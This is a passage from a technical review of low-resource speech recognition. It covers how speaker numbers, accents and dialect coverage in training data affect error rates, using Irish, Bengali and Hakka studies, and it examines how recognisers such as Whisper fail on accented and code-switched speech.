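| 5 | 600 | 49 | 231 |
| 15 | 200 | 144 | 602 |
| 120 | 25 | 882 | 2,027 |

The formula also limits the gain from longer recordings, because the effective sample approaches the number of speakers divided by ρ as *m* grows. With ρ = 0.1, the effective sample from five speakers can never exceed 50 utterances. It is already 49, so recording twice as much from each speaker adds less than one effective utterance.

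The value of 0.1 is an illustration. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to trials that assign whole groups of students, puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.20. The closest measurement in speech recognition concerns test sets. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, compared two recognisers on 25,741 utterances from recorded meetings and estimated the standard error of the difference in their WERs. Treating the utterances as independent gave 0.067 points. Grouping each speaker's utterances from a meeting into one block gave 0.153, because a recogniser that mishears a speaker once tends to mishear them again. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives a design effect of about 5.2. With an average of 191 utterances per block, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.02.

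The formula applies directly to test sets. The English test set of Yong and colleagues has about 3.2 hours of speech from only six people, so one unusual voice could shift the score noticeably. The standard deviations they report come from retraining the models and do not include this uncertainty.

For training data, the design effect is only an analogy, and it does not predict WER or CER. In the calculation above, going from five speakers to 15 multiplies the effective sample by 2.9 in any language, but the same change lowered CER by 8% of its starting value in Spanish, 9% in English and 34% in Mandarin. The design effect describes how well a sample estimates an average, whereas a recogniser learns several things at once, and ρ would be very different for each. Every sentence a person records has that person's accent, so ρ for accent is close to 1, and the thousandth sentence adds almost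 no new information about accent. The same person can read a different text every day, so ρ for vocabulary may be close to 0. This difference would explain why 40 hours from one American kept helping with American speech but did not help with non-native speakers.

Word counts from LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, fit this explanation. *More Speaking or More Speakers?* (Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) compares subsets of the corpus with different numbers of hours and readers. Ten hours from 24 readers contained 12,108 different words, and about ten hours from 251 readers contained 13,098. A hundred hours from the same 251 readers contained 41,572, so adding hours brought in far more new words than adding readers did.

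### Where the gains flatten

Berrebbi and colleagues built these subsets to study models that learn from transcribed and untranscribed speech together. They tested two methods. In self-training, a model learns from its own transcripts after a start on human ones, much as in the Arabic dialect project. Self-supervised learning is the kind of pretraining behind XLS-R and MMS, followed by fine-tuning on the transcribed speech. These are the word error rates with ten hours of transcribed speech and 108 hours of untranscribed speech, on LibriSpeech's harder development set:

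| Method | 24 speakers | 120 speakers | 251 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 28.3% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| Self-supervised, smaller model | 47.4% | 44.3% | 43.9% |
| Self-supervised, larger model | 52.6% | 49.7% | 48.9% |

Self-training benefited most from extra speakers, with an 18% reduction in WER between 24 and 120 speakers. This is probably because a first model trained on 24 voices transcribes unfamiliar voices badly, and those errors are then used as training data. The two self-supervised models improved by about 6%, and no method gained much beyond 120 speakers. With 25 transcribed hours, self-training had a WER of 17.7% with 120 speakers and 17.4% with 251.

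For the self-supervised models, the amount of untranscribed speech mattered much more. With ten transcribed hours, the larger model's WER averaged about 49% with about 100 untranscribed hours and 23% with about 400. Teams that start from a pretrained model get this benefit before recording anyone. Pretraining on many voices may also be why extra speakers in the fine-tuning data bring only modest gains. With MMS, for example, Yong and colleagues measured improvements of 8% to 9% for English and Spanish when going from five to 15 speakers.

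These experiments are a limited guide to other languages. Berrebbi and colleagues ran each self-training and self-supervised configuration once, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. All the speech was from English audiobooks, and the test readers came from the same source as the training readers. The researchers left the choice of accents to later research, so the plateau at 120 speakers has been shown only for people who sound broadly like the training speakers.

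The number of speakers a team needs depends on what it is building. In 2009, Barnard, Davel and van Heerden concluded that fewer than 50 speakers and 10 to 20 hours of speech were enough for a usable recogniser in a low-resource language, with the methods of the time. Keren and colleagues aimed for ten speakers per language, which is about where the gains from adding speakers had begun to flatten in English. However, with ten hours of audiobooks, results still improved when the number of speakers rose from 24 to 120, which suggests that a team able to find 30 or 50 speakers should use them rather than settle for ten.

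Large collections now limit how much each person can contribute. Banga, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Monsoon*, collected about 3,500 hours of conversation in each of seven Indian languages and kept every speaker below 0.2% of the corpus, or about seven hours. Most speakers contributed far less. The 13,731 speakers in the Hindi corpus averaged about 16 minutes each, and the 2,936 in the Kashmiri corpus averaged a little over an hour. *Monsoon* cites the speaker-count result of Yong and colleagues but does not test the cap separately. Its experiment with 1,000 hours of training data compared the full procedure with ordinary collection, but both used the same recruitment and differed only in checking, transcription and selection. Even with many speakers, a corpus can be unbalanced, and women provided only 19% of the Kashmiri audio.

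### Adding accents at a fixed number of speakers

Extra speakers often bring extra accents, which could explain why adding speakers helps. Yong and colleagues tested accents separately. They started with a group of speakers who all had the main accent, then replaced one with a speaker of a second accent, another with a speaker of a third, and so on up to five accents, keeping the number of speakers and hours the same. They used 20 speakers with an hour each for English, 15 with an hour each for Spanish and 15 with 45 minutes each for Mandarin.

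Adding more accents barely improved CER on unseen accents. In English and Spanish, CER fell slightly at first, then rose again as more accents were added. In Mandarin, it did not improve at all. Yong and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that handling unseen accents does not require more accents.

The experiment is a weak test of that claim, because it changed very little speech. Even with five accents, 16 of the 20 English speakers were American, and in Spanish and Mandarin, 11 of the 15 speakers in each language had the main accent. Yong and colleagues chose this design to imitate existing collections, where one accent usually dominates. But each new accent came from a single person, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of an Irish accent from the effect of one Irish reader. It also did not test an even split of speakers among five accents.

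The choice of accents matters even more. In English, the added accents were Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand, all native, while the test speakers were all non-native. Training on New Zealand vowels does little to help a model recognize English consonants as a Vietnamese speaker pronounces them. In Spanish, the added accents were all Latin American, and the test speakers all came from Spain. This mismatch is less severe because the speech of the Canary Islands and southern Spain shares several features with Latin American Spanish.

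The Mandarin additions came from Ningxia, Shanghai, Guangxi and Guangdong. Three of the seven test regions (Henan, Jiangsu and Jiangxi) border Anhui, where the main accent came from, so some of the replacements may have made the training data less representative of the test speakers. Averaging over all the test accents could also hide a gain on one of them.

Other experiments suggest that the accents a team adds do make a difference when they are close to those of the eventual users. Owodunni, Yadavalli and colleagues (2024), in *AccentFold*, worked with English spoken in many African accents. For each of 41 accents missing from the training data, they chose 20 training accents in three ways and fine-tuned XLS-R on each selection:

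| How they chose the 20 training accents | Average WER |
|---|---|
| At random | 36.7% |
| Nearest on the map | 34.8% |
| Most similar according to a speech model | 33.2% |

Training on similar accents outperformed training on random ones by 3.5 points, but Owodunni and colleagues did not hold the amount of speech constant. Their collection has more than 15,000 clips labelled Yoruba and fewer than 150 for many other accents, so a selection that included the large groups had far more training data. They also describe the test set inconsistently, as recordings of the target accent alone in one place and as the whole test portion, with 108 accents, in another. In a further test on one accent, Bini, the choice mattered less as the number of training accents grew. The result is good evidence that the choice of accents has an effect, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the size of that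 effect.

*Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024) compared training sets with roughly equal numbers of utterances. The researchers used a program to pick out Indian-accented English from a large pool of recordings and fine-tuned a recogniser on it. In relative terms, its WER on Indian-accented speech was 10.0% lower than after fine-tuning on a random sample of the pool, and 15.4% lower than after fine-tuning on a random sample without Indian accents. Recognition of American speech stayed about the same because every training set included some American recordings.

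Data from a single speaker can improve recognition of other speakers with the same accent. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapted a speech synthesiser to one speaker with an Indian or Korean accent, generated 500 utterances and fine-tuned a recogniser on them. WER for other speakers with that accent fell by five to ten points, from 20.5–28.1% to 15.3–22.2%. Fine-tuning on real recordings lowered it further, to 10.5–14.1%. In contrast, 40 hours of speech from one American did not improve recognition of non-native speakers.

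Recognition of an unseen accent can also improve for reasons unrelated to accent. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on native Dutch children lowered the WER for non-native adults from 42.1% to 28.4%, and fine-tuning on native elderly speakers lowered it to 28.2%. The researchers warn that this may be a corpus effect, because all the groups came from one collection with many short, spontaneous sentences, and a model that learns to handle such sentences does better on every group. A corpus effect could also explain the Spanish and Mandarin results of Yong and colleagues, whose training and test speakers came from the same collections.

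If so, extra hours and speakers helped partly by familiarising the model with the collection, and swapping a few accents would not change that. A team that cannot predict who its users will be should still put speaker numbers first, but a team that knows should choose its extra speakers from those users' accents. A Swahili project that expects callers from Mombasa and Kisumu will probably serve both better by recruiting in both, but it should not rely on either group to prepare the recogniser for callers from elsewhere.

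## What happens when a dialect is missing from the training data

Many teams record mostly one dialect and leave the others for later. *Automatic Speech Recognition for the Basaà Language* (2026) describes the first recogniser for Basaà, a language of Cameroon with twelve dialects. The recogniser, XLS-R fine-tuned on about 14 hours of speech, mostly from one dialect, reached a WER of 14.13%. This single figure does not show the error rate for speakers of the other eleven. Measuring the effect of leaving out a dialect requires two recognisers, one trained with the dialect and one without it, and a test set of speech from people who speak it.

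### Leaving out one dialect of Irish

Irish has three main dialects: Ulster in the north, Connacht in the west and Munster in the south. They differ in pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar. None is a spoken standard, so a team cannot build a recogniser for a standard dialect first and add the others later.

Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, fine-tuned XLS-R on 12 training sets with different proportions of each dialect. They tested every model on the same 2.5 hours of read speech, balanced by dialect and gender, from speakers who were not in the training data. They left out the language model, a separate component trained on text that steers a recogniser towards likely word sequences. Irish text collections do not label dialects, so a language model could have favoured one of them unnoticed. Leaving it out raised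 all the error rates, so the differences between them are more informative than the rates themselves.

Four of the training sets contain nearly the same amount of speech. One has 11 hours from each dialect. Each of the others leaves out one dialect and has 16 hours from each of the remaining two. All four also include five hours from non-native speakers, which Lonergan and colleagues added so that the reduced sets would be large enough to train on. These are the WERs:

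| Training set | Hours | Ulster speakers | Connacht speakers | Munster speakers | All speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three dialects | 37.5 | 39.7% | 34.2% | 34.1% | 36.4% |
| Without Ulster | 37.9 | 52.7% | 36.0% | 33.0% | 41.7% |
| Without Connacht | 36.7 | 40.5% | 39.1% | 34.7% | 38.0% |
| Without Munster | 37.2 | 40.5% | 38.1% | 46.2% | 42.2% |

Leaving out Ulster raised the WER by 13.0 points for Ulster speakers and lowered it by 1.1 points for Munster speakers. It also raised the WER by 1.8 points for Connacht speakers, even though the model was trained on five more hours of Connacht speech. Leaving out Munster raised the WER for all three groups, by 12.1 points for Munster speakers, 3.9 for Connacht speakers and 0.8 for Ulster speakers.

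This experiment comes closer than the pooling comparisons to showing how a team should allocate a fixed number of hours of speech. Dividing about 37 hours among three dialects gave a lower average WER than dividing them between any two, but Lonergan and colleagues did not train a model on one dialect alone.

More speech from the other dialects does not make up for a missing one. The remaining training sets include up to 30 hours per dialect of spontaneous speech, mostly from broadcasts. Ordering some of the sets by how much Ulster speech they contain shows what it does for Ulster speakers:

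| Ulster hours | Total hours | Ulster speakers | Munster speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.9 | 52.7% | 33.0% |
| 0 | 97.9 | 46.1% | 22.8% |
| 11 | 37.5 | 39.7% | 34.1% |
| 16 | 53.5 | 37.4% | 30.7% |
| 46 | 83.5 | 31.0% | 25.8% |
| 46 | 143.5 | 26.3% | 20.0% |

Sixty extra hours of Connacht and Munster speech lowered the WER for Ulster speakers by 6.6 points, but their WER was still higher than with a corpus less than half the size that included 11 hours of Ulster speech. The same 60 hours lowered the WER for Munster speakers by 10.2 points, so the gap between the two groups grew from 19.7 points to 23.3. A team that kept recording in the south and west would improve its average WER while Ulster speakers fell further behind.

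### Balanced hours and unequal results

The word error rate (WER) differed between dialects even when the training data had equal hours of each. With all 143.5 hours, 46 from each dialect, the WER was 26.3% for Ulster speakers, 23.7% for Connacht speakers and 20.0% for Munster speakers. It was also highest for Ulster speakers with the smaller balanced sets.

One reason is probably that Ulster is the most distinct of the three dialects. *Towards spoken dialect identification of Irish* (2023) reports that a classifier identified Ulster speech from sound alone with about 94% accuracy but did much worse at separating Connacht from Munster. In a balanced corpus, some of the Munster recordings therefore also help the system recognize Connacht speakers, but fewer recordings resemble Ulster speech. This does not explain why Munster speakers did better than Connacht speakers.

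The recordings may also have been less balanced than their hours suggest. Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2024) note in *Low-resource speech recognition and dialect identification of Irish in a multi-task framework* that Ulster contributors to their main collection of read speech had only 3,000 different prompts, so their recordings contain less varied text. If the 2023 training sets used the same recordings, an hour of Ulster speech contained fewer new words than an hour of Munster speech.

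Lonergan and colleagues tested which dialect was worth adding by extending the balanced 53.5-hour set with 30 hours of one dialect at a time. Adding Ulster speech gave the lowest overall WER, 28.5%, compared with 29.1% for Munster and 30.4% for Connacht. It also left the smallest gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, 5.2 points, while adding Munster speech widened the gap to 10.9 points. They concluded that future collection should concentrate on Ulster, with perhaps some extra weight on Munster.

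Munster speech helped Connacht speakers more than Connacht speech helped Munster speakers. For Connacht speakers, leaving out Munster speech was almost as harmful as leaving out their own dialect (3.9 points against 4.9). For Munster speakers, leaving out Connacht speech worsened results by only 0.6 points. Lonergan and colleagues interpret Connacht as a middle dialect, which matches its place on the map. Speech from the dialects on either side helps Connacht speakers, while the dialects at the ends need their own recordings. They had expected speech from a middle dialect to help everyone most, but found the opposite.

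A team that can afford to record only two of the three dialects has to choose which one to leave out. Of the two-dialect training sets, the one without Connacht had the lowest average WER, and its worst-group error was 40.5%, against 46.2% without Munster and 52.7% without Ulster. The distance between two dialects is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this result. A map might have suggested it, but the reliable way to find out is to train with each dialect left out in turn, which requires some recordings of all three.

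Lonergan and colleagues' experiment was small, with about 50 minutes of test speech per dialect and one reported result for each training set. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026), a study of Garhwali, a language of the Indian Himalayas, shows the risk of relying on one result. It repeated its training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training, and found that three plausible techniques gave no consistent improvement. Differences of one or two points in the Irish tables could therefore be due to chance, including the rise for Connacht speakers when Ulster was missing, but chance is unlikely to explain increases of 12 and 13 points. The WERs are also too high for practical use, and a missing dialect might affect a recogniser with a language model and more data to a greater or lesser extent.

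### Later Irish systems

Larger Irish systems have much lower error rates, but the differences between dialects remain. In the 2024 paper, Lonergan and colleagues trained on 290 hours of speech. Their best model for recognising speech and dialect together, before they changed its architecture, had a WER of 16.4% for Ulster speakers, 18.2% for Connacht and 15.2% for Munster. Ulster no longer had the highest error rate, perhaps partly because about a fifth of the Ulster speech in the test set came from audiobooks.

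Ulster speakers had the highest error rate again in the next system. Lonergan, Saratxaga and colleagues (2025), in *Fotheidil*, first trained a recogniser on 398 hours of transcribed speech: 165 from Connacht, 124 from Munster, 91 from Ulster and 18 from non-native speakers. They then used it to transcribe 3,230 hours of Irish-language radio, including about 1,000 hours of a programme that mainly features Ulster speakers, and trained a second recogniser on everything. These are the WERs on read speech:

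| Recogniser | Ulster | Connacht | Munster | Non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed speech only | 18.5% | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| With machine-transcribed radio | 15.3% | 13.1% | 10.2% | 12.6% |
| With radio and a stronger language model | 12.7% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

The radio recordings lowered the WER by 3.2 points for Ulster speakers and by less than a point for everyone else, even though the first recogniser made the most mistakes on Ulster speech. The second recogniser also trained for more passes through its data, but that alone would not obviously favour one dialect. Adding radio recordings is an inexpensive way to reduce the gap for a dialect with a radio station, although the team still needs enough transcribed speech to build the first recogniser. The amount of transcribed speech does not fully explain the remaining differences, since Munster speakers had the lowest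 error rates with 41 fewer transcribed hours than Connacht speakers.

Other Irish collections are less balanced. *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)* (2026) used a program to classify the pronunciation in 12,311 recordings. The program labelled 8,451 as closest to Munster, 593 to Connacht and 229 to Ulster. Raj and Conway (2026) point out in *BlasBench* that the two public Irish test sets do not label dialect, so outside researchers cannot easily check how recognisers handle each one.

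### Regional Bengali and the loss of dialect words

The difficulty for the Irish models was mostly unfamiliar pronunciation. In regional Bengali, the words and grammar can be unfamiliar too. Standard Bengali *ami jai na* ("I don't go") becomes roughly *ai no jai* in Chittagong, with a different pronoun and the negative before the verb.

For *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects* (2025), Dipto, Hossain and colleagues recorded 78 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from 394 people in ten regions of Bangladesh. They hired transcribers from each region, and a linguist checked the transcripts. The best existing recogniser they tested, a version of Whisper that had won a competition on standard Bengali, had an average word error rate of 81% across the ten regions. Fine-tuning it on the regional recordings lowered this to 70%.

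Dipto and colleagues also measured the share of words in each region's recordings that did not occur in a large collection of standard Bengali. For a small sample, they counted how many dialect words the recogniser transcribed exactly, which they call dialect recall. Six of the regions show the range:

| Region | Hours of training speech | Words not in the standard collection | WER before fine-tuning | WER after | Dialect recall after |
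|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangail | 4.9 | 23% | 49% | 36% | 47% |
| Habiganj | 4.3 | 54% | 79% | 65% | 34% |
| Sylhet | 13.6 | 50% | 87% | 75% | 53% |
| Sandwip | 4.8 | 53% | 92% | 82% | 34% |
| Chittagong | 6.6 | 63% | 93% | 85% | 20% |
| Kishoreganj | 7.7 | 47% | 92% | 86% | 16% |

Sylhet had nearly three times as much training speech as Tangail but twice the word error rate (WER). Regions with more unfamiliar words tended to have higher WERs. Across all ten regions, the correlation was about 0.76 after fine-tuning, but it fell to about 0.45 without Tangail, so vocabulary is only part of the explanation.

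Before fine-tuning, the recogniser transcribed between 1% and 9% of the sampled dialect words correctly. It often left out the rest or replaced them with similar-sounding standard words. Fine-tuning raised the share transcribed correctly to between 16% and 53%, a larger relative improvement than the WERs suggest. The sample had only about 50 dialect words per region, so the regional figures are rough.

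These results differ from the Irish ones in that Dipto and colleagues fine-tuned one model on all ten regions together, without leaving any out, so they measured the benefit of adding regional speech as a whole. Some of that benefit may come from the model learning to handle spontaneous speech and phone microphones. Their view that vocabulary matters more than sound is plausible, but their acoustic evidence for it is weak. They found no regional clusters in measurements of pitch, loudness and voice quality, but these measurements do not capture how people pronounce particular consonants.

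Dhasmana and colleagues counted the same kind of replacement in Garhwali, using a Hindi spell-checker to find non-Hindi words in the reference transcripts. A recogniser fine-tuned on Hindi transcribed only 4.2% of these words correctly and turned 37.3% of them into Hindi words. A recogniser fine-tuned on Garhwali transcribed 34.8% correctly but still turned 23.3% into Hindi words. The count includes English words written in the Hindi script, so it overstates the number of Garhwali words. These errors are easy to miss because the output is made of real words, which a reader who doesn't know what the speaker said may take for ordinary Hindi.

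Recording a close relative of the missing dialect may help, but relatedness doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do. In the same study, models generally did better on varieties closer to their training language in the language family tree, but the correlation was weak (0.33, and 0.27 for dialects alone). A model fine-tuned on Marwari, from Rajasthan, did well on Kumaoni, a Himalayan variety from a different branch. Both are non-standard varieties, and models fine-tuned on a non-standard variety had slightly lower error on other non-standard varieties.

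### When accent causes the wrong language

Some speakers get a useless transcript because the recogniser assigns their speech to the wrong language. When nobody specifies the language, Whisper scores the languages it covers, places a marker for the highest-scoring one at the start of the output, and then generates the text. If the marker is wrong, the text usually comes out in the wrong language, even when the recording is clear.

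Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, measured how often the small version of Whisper identified the language correctly in 1,000 English recordings for each of many accents. It identified English every time for Midwestern American speech, 91.8% of the time for Welsh speech, 75.2% for Singaporean speech and 61.4% for Malaysian speech. Hindi showed a similar pattern, with accuracy of 81.4% for native speakers and 57.8% for speakers whose first language was Kashmiri. One person may have contributed many of the recordings, so these figures are less certain than they would be if each recording came from a different speaker.

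In a demonstration with five people in Singapore, one participant spoke English to a simulated hotel front desk, and Whisper transcribed the request in Malay or Indonesian. That transcript would be useless to a hotel, even if Whisper could have handled the participant's English well.

Feng and colleagues trained a small classifier on Whisper's numerical representations to choose the language instead. They used 16,000 recordings in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian and Malay, covering 24 accents. On a test set in the same languages, the classifier raised language accuracy from 71.5% to 97.2% and lowered Whisper's WER from 139.4% to 31.7%. The WER of the larger Whisper model, which already made fewer language errors, fell from 40.4% to 28.6%.

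The classifier had an easier task than Whisper because it chose among five languages instead of about a hundred. A simpler standard classifier trained on the same recordings also reached 93.9% accuracy, so much of the gain probably came from the shorter list of languages and the accented training data. Feng and colleagues note that the improvement comes mainly from avoiding output in the wrong language, and that errors within each language remain.

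Often the simplest remedy is to set the language in advance, as a phone line for Swahili speakers can do. This is not possible when the language is missing from the model's list, as Irish is from Whisper's. Raj and Conway found that all four Whisper versions they tested had WERs above 100% on Irish and often produced fluent English unrelated to the recording.

### Adding the dialect as a label

A recogniser can also account for dialect as it transcribes. One method, dialect conditioning, trains the model to produce a dialect label along with the text. This is most useful when speakers of different dialects have different ways of writing the same meaning or pronouncing the same character.

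Taiwanese Hakka is an endangered Chinese language with this problem. Its speakers use both Chinese characters and a romanised spelling, and "he is angry" has different characters in different dialects. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Aware Modeling and Conditioning for Low-Resource Taiwanese Hakka Speech Processing*, trained recognisers from scratch on 74 hours of speech, with 18 speakers from each of three dialects. They compared several places for the label:

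| Position of the dialect label | CER, Chinese characters | Syllable error rate, romanised |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.57% | 7.99% |
| At the end | 5.41% | 7.76% |
| At the start | 10.54% | 12.88% |
| After every character or syllable | 2.71% | 4.98% |

Repeating the dialect label halved the character error rate, while giving the label only once at the start nearly doubled the rate. Peng and colleagues suggest that an opening label biases the model's state before it produces any words. Repetition keeps information about the dialect available throughout, including where the model has to choose between two characters.

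The size of the gain is uncertain because the test set has only three speakers, one for each dialect, so the quirks of one person's voice can affect a third of the result. Peng and colleagues also tested the model with a wrong dialect label every time. It still did better than the baseline on characters and about as well on romanised text, so some of the improvement must come from something other than knowing the dialect, though they do not identify what.

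Labels at the start also made the Irish recogniser less accurate. In the 2024 paper, adding dialect identification to the recogniser's task raised its WER from 15.8% to 18.1%. The best arrangement still had a WER of 16.7%, and it identified the dialect correctly 80% of the time.

Conditional entropy, the measure of how uncertain the text *Y* is given the sound *X*, helps explain when a label can add anything. If *D* is the speaker's true dialect,

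H(*Y*|*X*, *D*) ≤ H(*Y*|*X*),

so knowing the dialect can only reduce the uncertainty. Suppose two dialects pronounce a word the same way but write it differently, and the recording gives no other clue. With equal numbers of speakers, the uncertainty is one bit without the dialect and zero with it. But if the model guesses the dialect from the same recording, the guess is a function of *X* and adds no information:

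H(*Y*|*X*, *D̂*) = H(*Y*|*X*).

A guessed label can still make the pattern easier to learn, which may be what happened in Hakka, but a label from outside the recording can also add information. The pooled Arabic model had a lower WER when it was given the correct dialect than when it had to predict it. A team could ask callers to choose their dialect in a phone menu. This is better than inferring it from their registered home district, because people move and may not speak the dialect of their district. Labels cannot replace missing recordings, however, because a model has learned nothing to associate with the label of a dialect it never trained on.

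### Why dialects mattered and added accents did not

Yong and colleagues found that adding accents to the training data barely improved recognition of unseen accents. Removing a dialect from the Irish data raised the WER for speakers of that dialect by 13.0 points for Ulster, 12.1 for Munster and only 4.9 for Connacht. These results are compatible because the first experiment measured the effect of adding other accents, while the second measured the effect of removing the speakers' own dialect.

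Yong and colleagues tested unseen accents, while Lonergan and colleagues tested speakers whose dialect was either in the training data or missing from it. The second study also suggests limited transfer to unseen varieties, since 60 more hours of other dialects helped Ulster speakers less than 11 hours of Ulster speech did. Together, the experiments suggest that recordings help the speakers they represent, and help others to the extent that their speech is similar. Recognition could work fairly well for Connacht speakers without Connacht training data because Munster speech was similar enough.

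The amount of added speech also differed greatly. Each new accent in the English experiment came from one person and made up a twentieth of the data, while each Irish dialect made up 11 of about 37 hours. One hour from one speaker may be too little for a recogniser to learn an accent.

Unfamiliar words probably matter too, as the Bengali results suggest. Pretraining on audio without transcripts can prepare a model for many pronunciations, but the model has to learn from transcripts which words a community uses and how to write them. Vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation for Irish. Lonergan and colleagues think their models mostly captured the sounds of the dialects, and XLS-R had no Irish in its pretraining data, so even the pronunciation was new to it, whereas the model in the accent experiment had been pretrained on English, Spanish and Mandarin.

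The experiments differ in all these ways, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes. Separating the effects would require adding many hours of speech from several speakers of one accent, then testing on speakers with and without that accent.

It is also unclear how little speech from a dialect would be enough. The Irish training sets jump from no Ulster speech to 11 hours, and WER for Ulster speakers fell by about 1.2 points per hour between the two, compared with about 0.2 points per hour from 16 to 46 hours. The first hours clearly help the most, but the experiment doesn't show whether three hours would bring most of the benefit or very little.

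## How recognisers fail on code-switched speech

A recogniser that picks one language for a whole recording can choose the wrong one because of the speaker's accent. When the speaker mixes two languages, any single choice is wrong for part of the recording. Code-switching is common in much of the world, but recordings of it are scarce, partly because collection projects screen it out.

### How collection removes mixed speech

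Screening often starts with the reading prompts. Kohler (2021), in *Usage of foriegn words*, a reply on the Common Voice forum, advised contributors to avoid foreign words wherever possible. In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages and took the reading prompts from magazines, government publications and Wikipedia. For the same purpose, they ran a language identifier on the text and excluded any whose most likely language was not the expected one. A Zulu sentence with one English word would probably pass this check, but a sentence that was half English might not.

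At least one English prompt got through, and the speaker read part of it in Zulu, saying *ekhombisa* where the text had "which shows". The recogniser transcribed the Zulu correctly, but the scoring program counted it as an error because the reference was in English.

Instructions can also reduce code-switching in spontaneous speech. Diack and colleagues call code-switching prevalent in the region, but they asked WAXAL contributors to describe pictures in their native language. The instruction probably led some people to avoid English or French words they would normally use, but this is an inference from its wording.

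A Kenyan project, *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026), kept more of the mixing. Its transcribers tagged switched words in spontaneous recordings of five languages. Reviewers also checked that contributors spoke the right language, but only 0.06% of rejections were for a language mismatch, such as more English than expected, so this check removed very little mixed speech. The figure doesn't measure how many English words contributors avoided.

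Teams that gather existing audio often use automatic language filters. *The Greek podcast corpus* (2024) removed segments that mixed Greek and English, such as the Greek for "follow me on Instagram", because the tool that matched words to times in the audio handled only one language. *MOSEL* (2024) ran Whisper's language detector on about 9,000 hours of parliamentary recordings labelled as Maltese and dropped the 23% that the detector assigned to other languages. Its own spot check had found that some of the segments detected as Italian or Arabic were Maltese. Whether those speakers were code-switching is unknown, but a detector that has to choose one language could easily make this mistake with mixed speech.

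*Granary* (2025) describes dropping samples with several languages from European recordings, where the second language usually came from an interpreter, and reports that removing recordings with mismatched language labels significantly improved recognition. But dropping multilingual samples also removes speech in which bilingual speakers switch languages.

Flagging the recordings avoids the loss. *WorldSpeech* (2026) audited South African parliament recordings labelled as Afrikaans and found that 18% of the hours were in English. The researchers kept these hours and added the detected language to each segment, so users can decide what to exclude. For *CS-YODAS* (2026), Yan, Wang and colleagues searched a large YouTube collection for code-switching and recovered 313 hours across seven matrix languages. African collections are much smaller. *Voice of a Continent* (2025) lists 14.3 hours of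 South African soap operas that mix English with four Bantu languages, and 10.5 hours of mixed Sepedi and English.

### What happens at a switch

With mixed speech, Whisper's single language marker helps one language at the other's expense. Ugan, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *PIER*, tested the large version of Whisper on conversations that mix Egyptian Arabic and English. They let it choose the language, then set the language to Arabic, then to English. They measured the WER on all words and, for the recordings that contained switches, the error rate on the English words alone:

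| Language setting | WER, all words | Error rate, English words |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper chooses | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| Arabic | 53.9% | 70.8% |
| English | 103.8% | 38.8% |

Whisper made the fewest errors on English words when set to English, but the rest of the transcript was useless. When set to Arabic, it got about seven in ten English words wrong, so neither setting suits a person who uses both languages.

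A recogniser's output vocabulary can also limit what it transcribes. When Diack and colleagues fine-tuned MMS on WAXAL, they replaced its output characters with those found in each language's transcripts. A model fine-tuned this way cannot write a letter that is missing from the transcripts. Yoruba spelling has no *v*, so a model with a purely Yoruba alphabet could not write "love", however clearly someone said it.

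The text that a model such as Whisper has already produced also influences its choice of the next word. Suppose a sound fits an English word ten times better than it fits the closest Swahili word. If the preceding Swahili text makes the English word a hundred times less likely than the Swahili one, the model will choose the Swahili word. Ugan, Pham and Waibel (2025), in *Adapting Language Balance in Code-Switching Speech*, call this context bias and consider it the central challenge in recognising code-switched speech.

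The inserted words may then disappear. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) gives the example of a Swahili speaker describing building work. The human transcript begins *Tunafanya kazi ya plasta work na leo tumefanya extenary plasta work* ("We do plaster work, and today we have done external plaster work"). The speaker then says that the job is 90% finished and that the inside walls are next. Meta's Omnilingual model transcribed the opening as *Tunafanya kazi ya ambayo tumefanya*, roughly "We do the work of which we have done", and left out every later mention of plaster. A reader would learn that something is 90% finished but not what.

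The WER for this transcript is not much worse than for a good one. The reference has 29 words, of which eight are English, some with Swahili-style spellings. Omnilingual missed all eight and made three other errors, so its WER is 11/29, or 38%. Google's Gemini 3.6 wrote "plaster work" at every mention, but its WER is still 28% without adjusting for spelling. Five of its eight errors come from the transcriber's spellings, such as *plasta* and *weki*. The other three may partly reflect a mistake in the reference, where the transcriber wrote *na leo* ("and today"). All four systems whose output Ashungafac and colleagues show have *ambayo* ("which") there instead.

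A recogniser can also translate speech instead of transcribing it. *CoSE-E* (Gupta, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested eight systems on synthetic speech that mixed English with Spanish, French, German or Mandarin. When no language was set, Whisper detected one language and translated the rest into English. Its WER ranged from 16.1% on Spanish-English speech to 149.4% on Mandarin-English speech. A translation can keep the meaning, but it is no use to a court or a linguist who needs the speaker's words.

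Sometimes the recogniser writes what it hears as words of the wrong language. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025) gives the example of the English word "pumping", which a recogniser wrote as a similar-sounding Mandarin word. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Okocha and Grant (2026) report the opposite error in a test on English and Yoruba. Nvidia's Parakeet recogniser transcribed *mo love airports, but mo hate flying*, in which *mo* is Yoruba for "I", as "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying".

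### Measuring how much speakers mix

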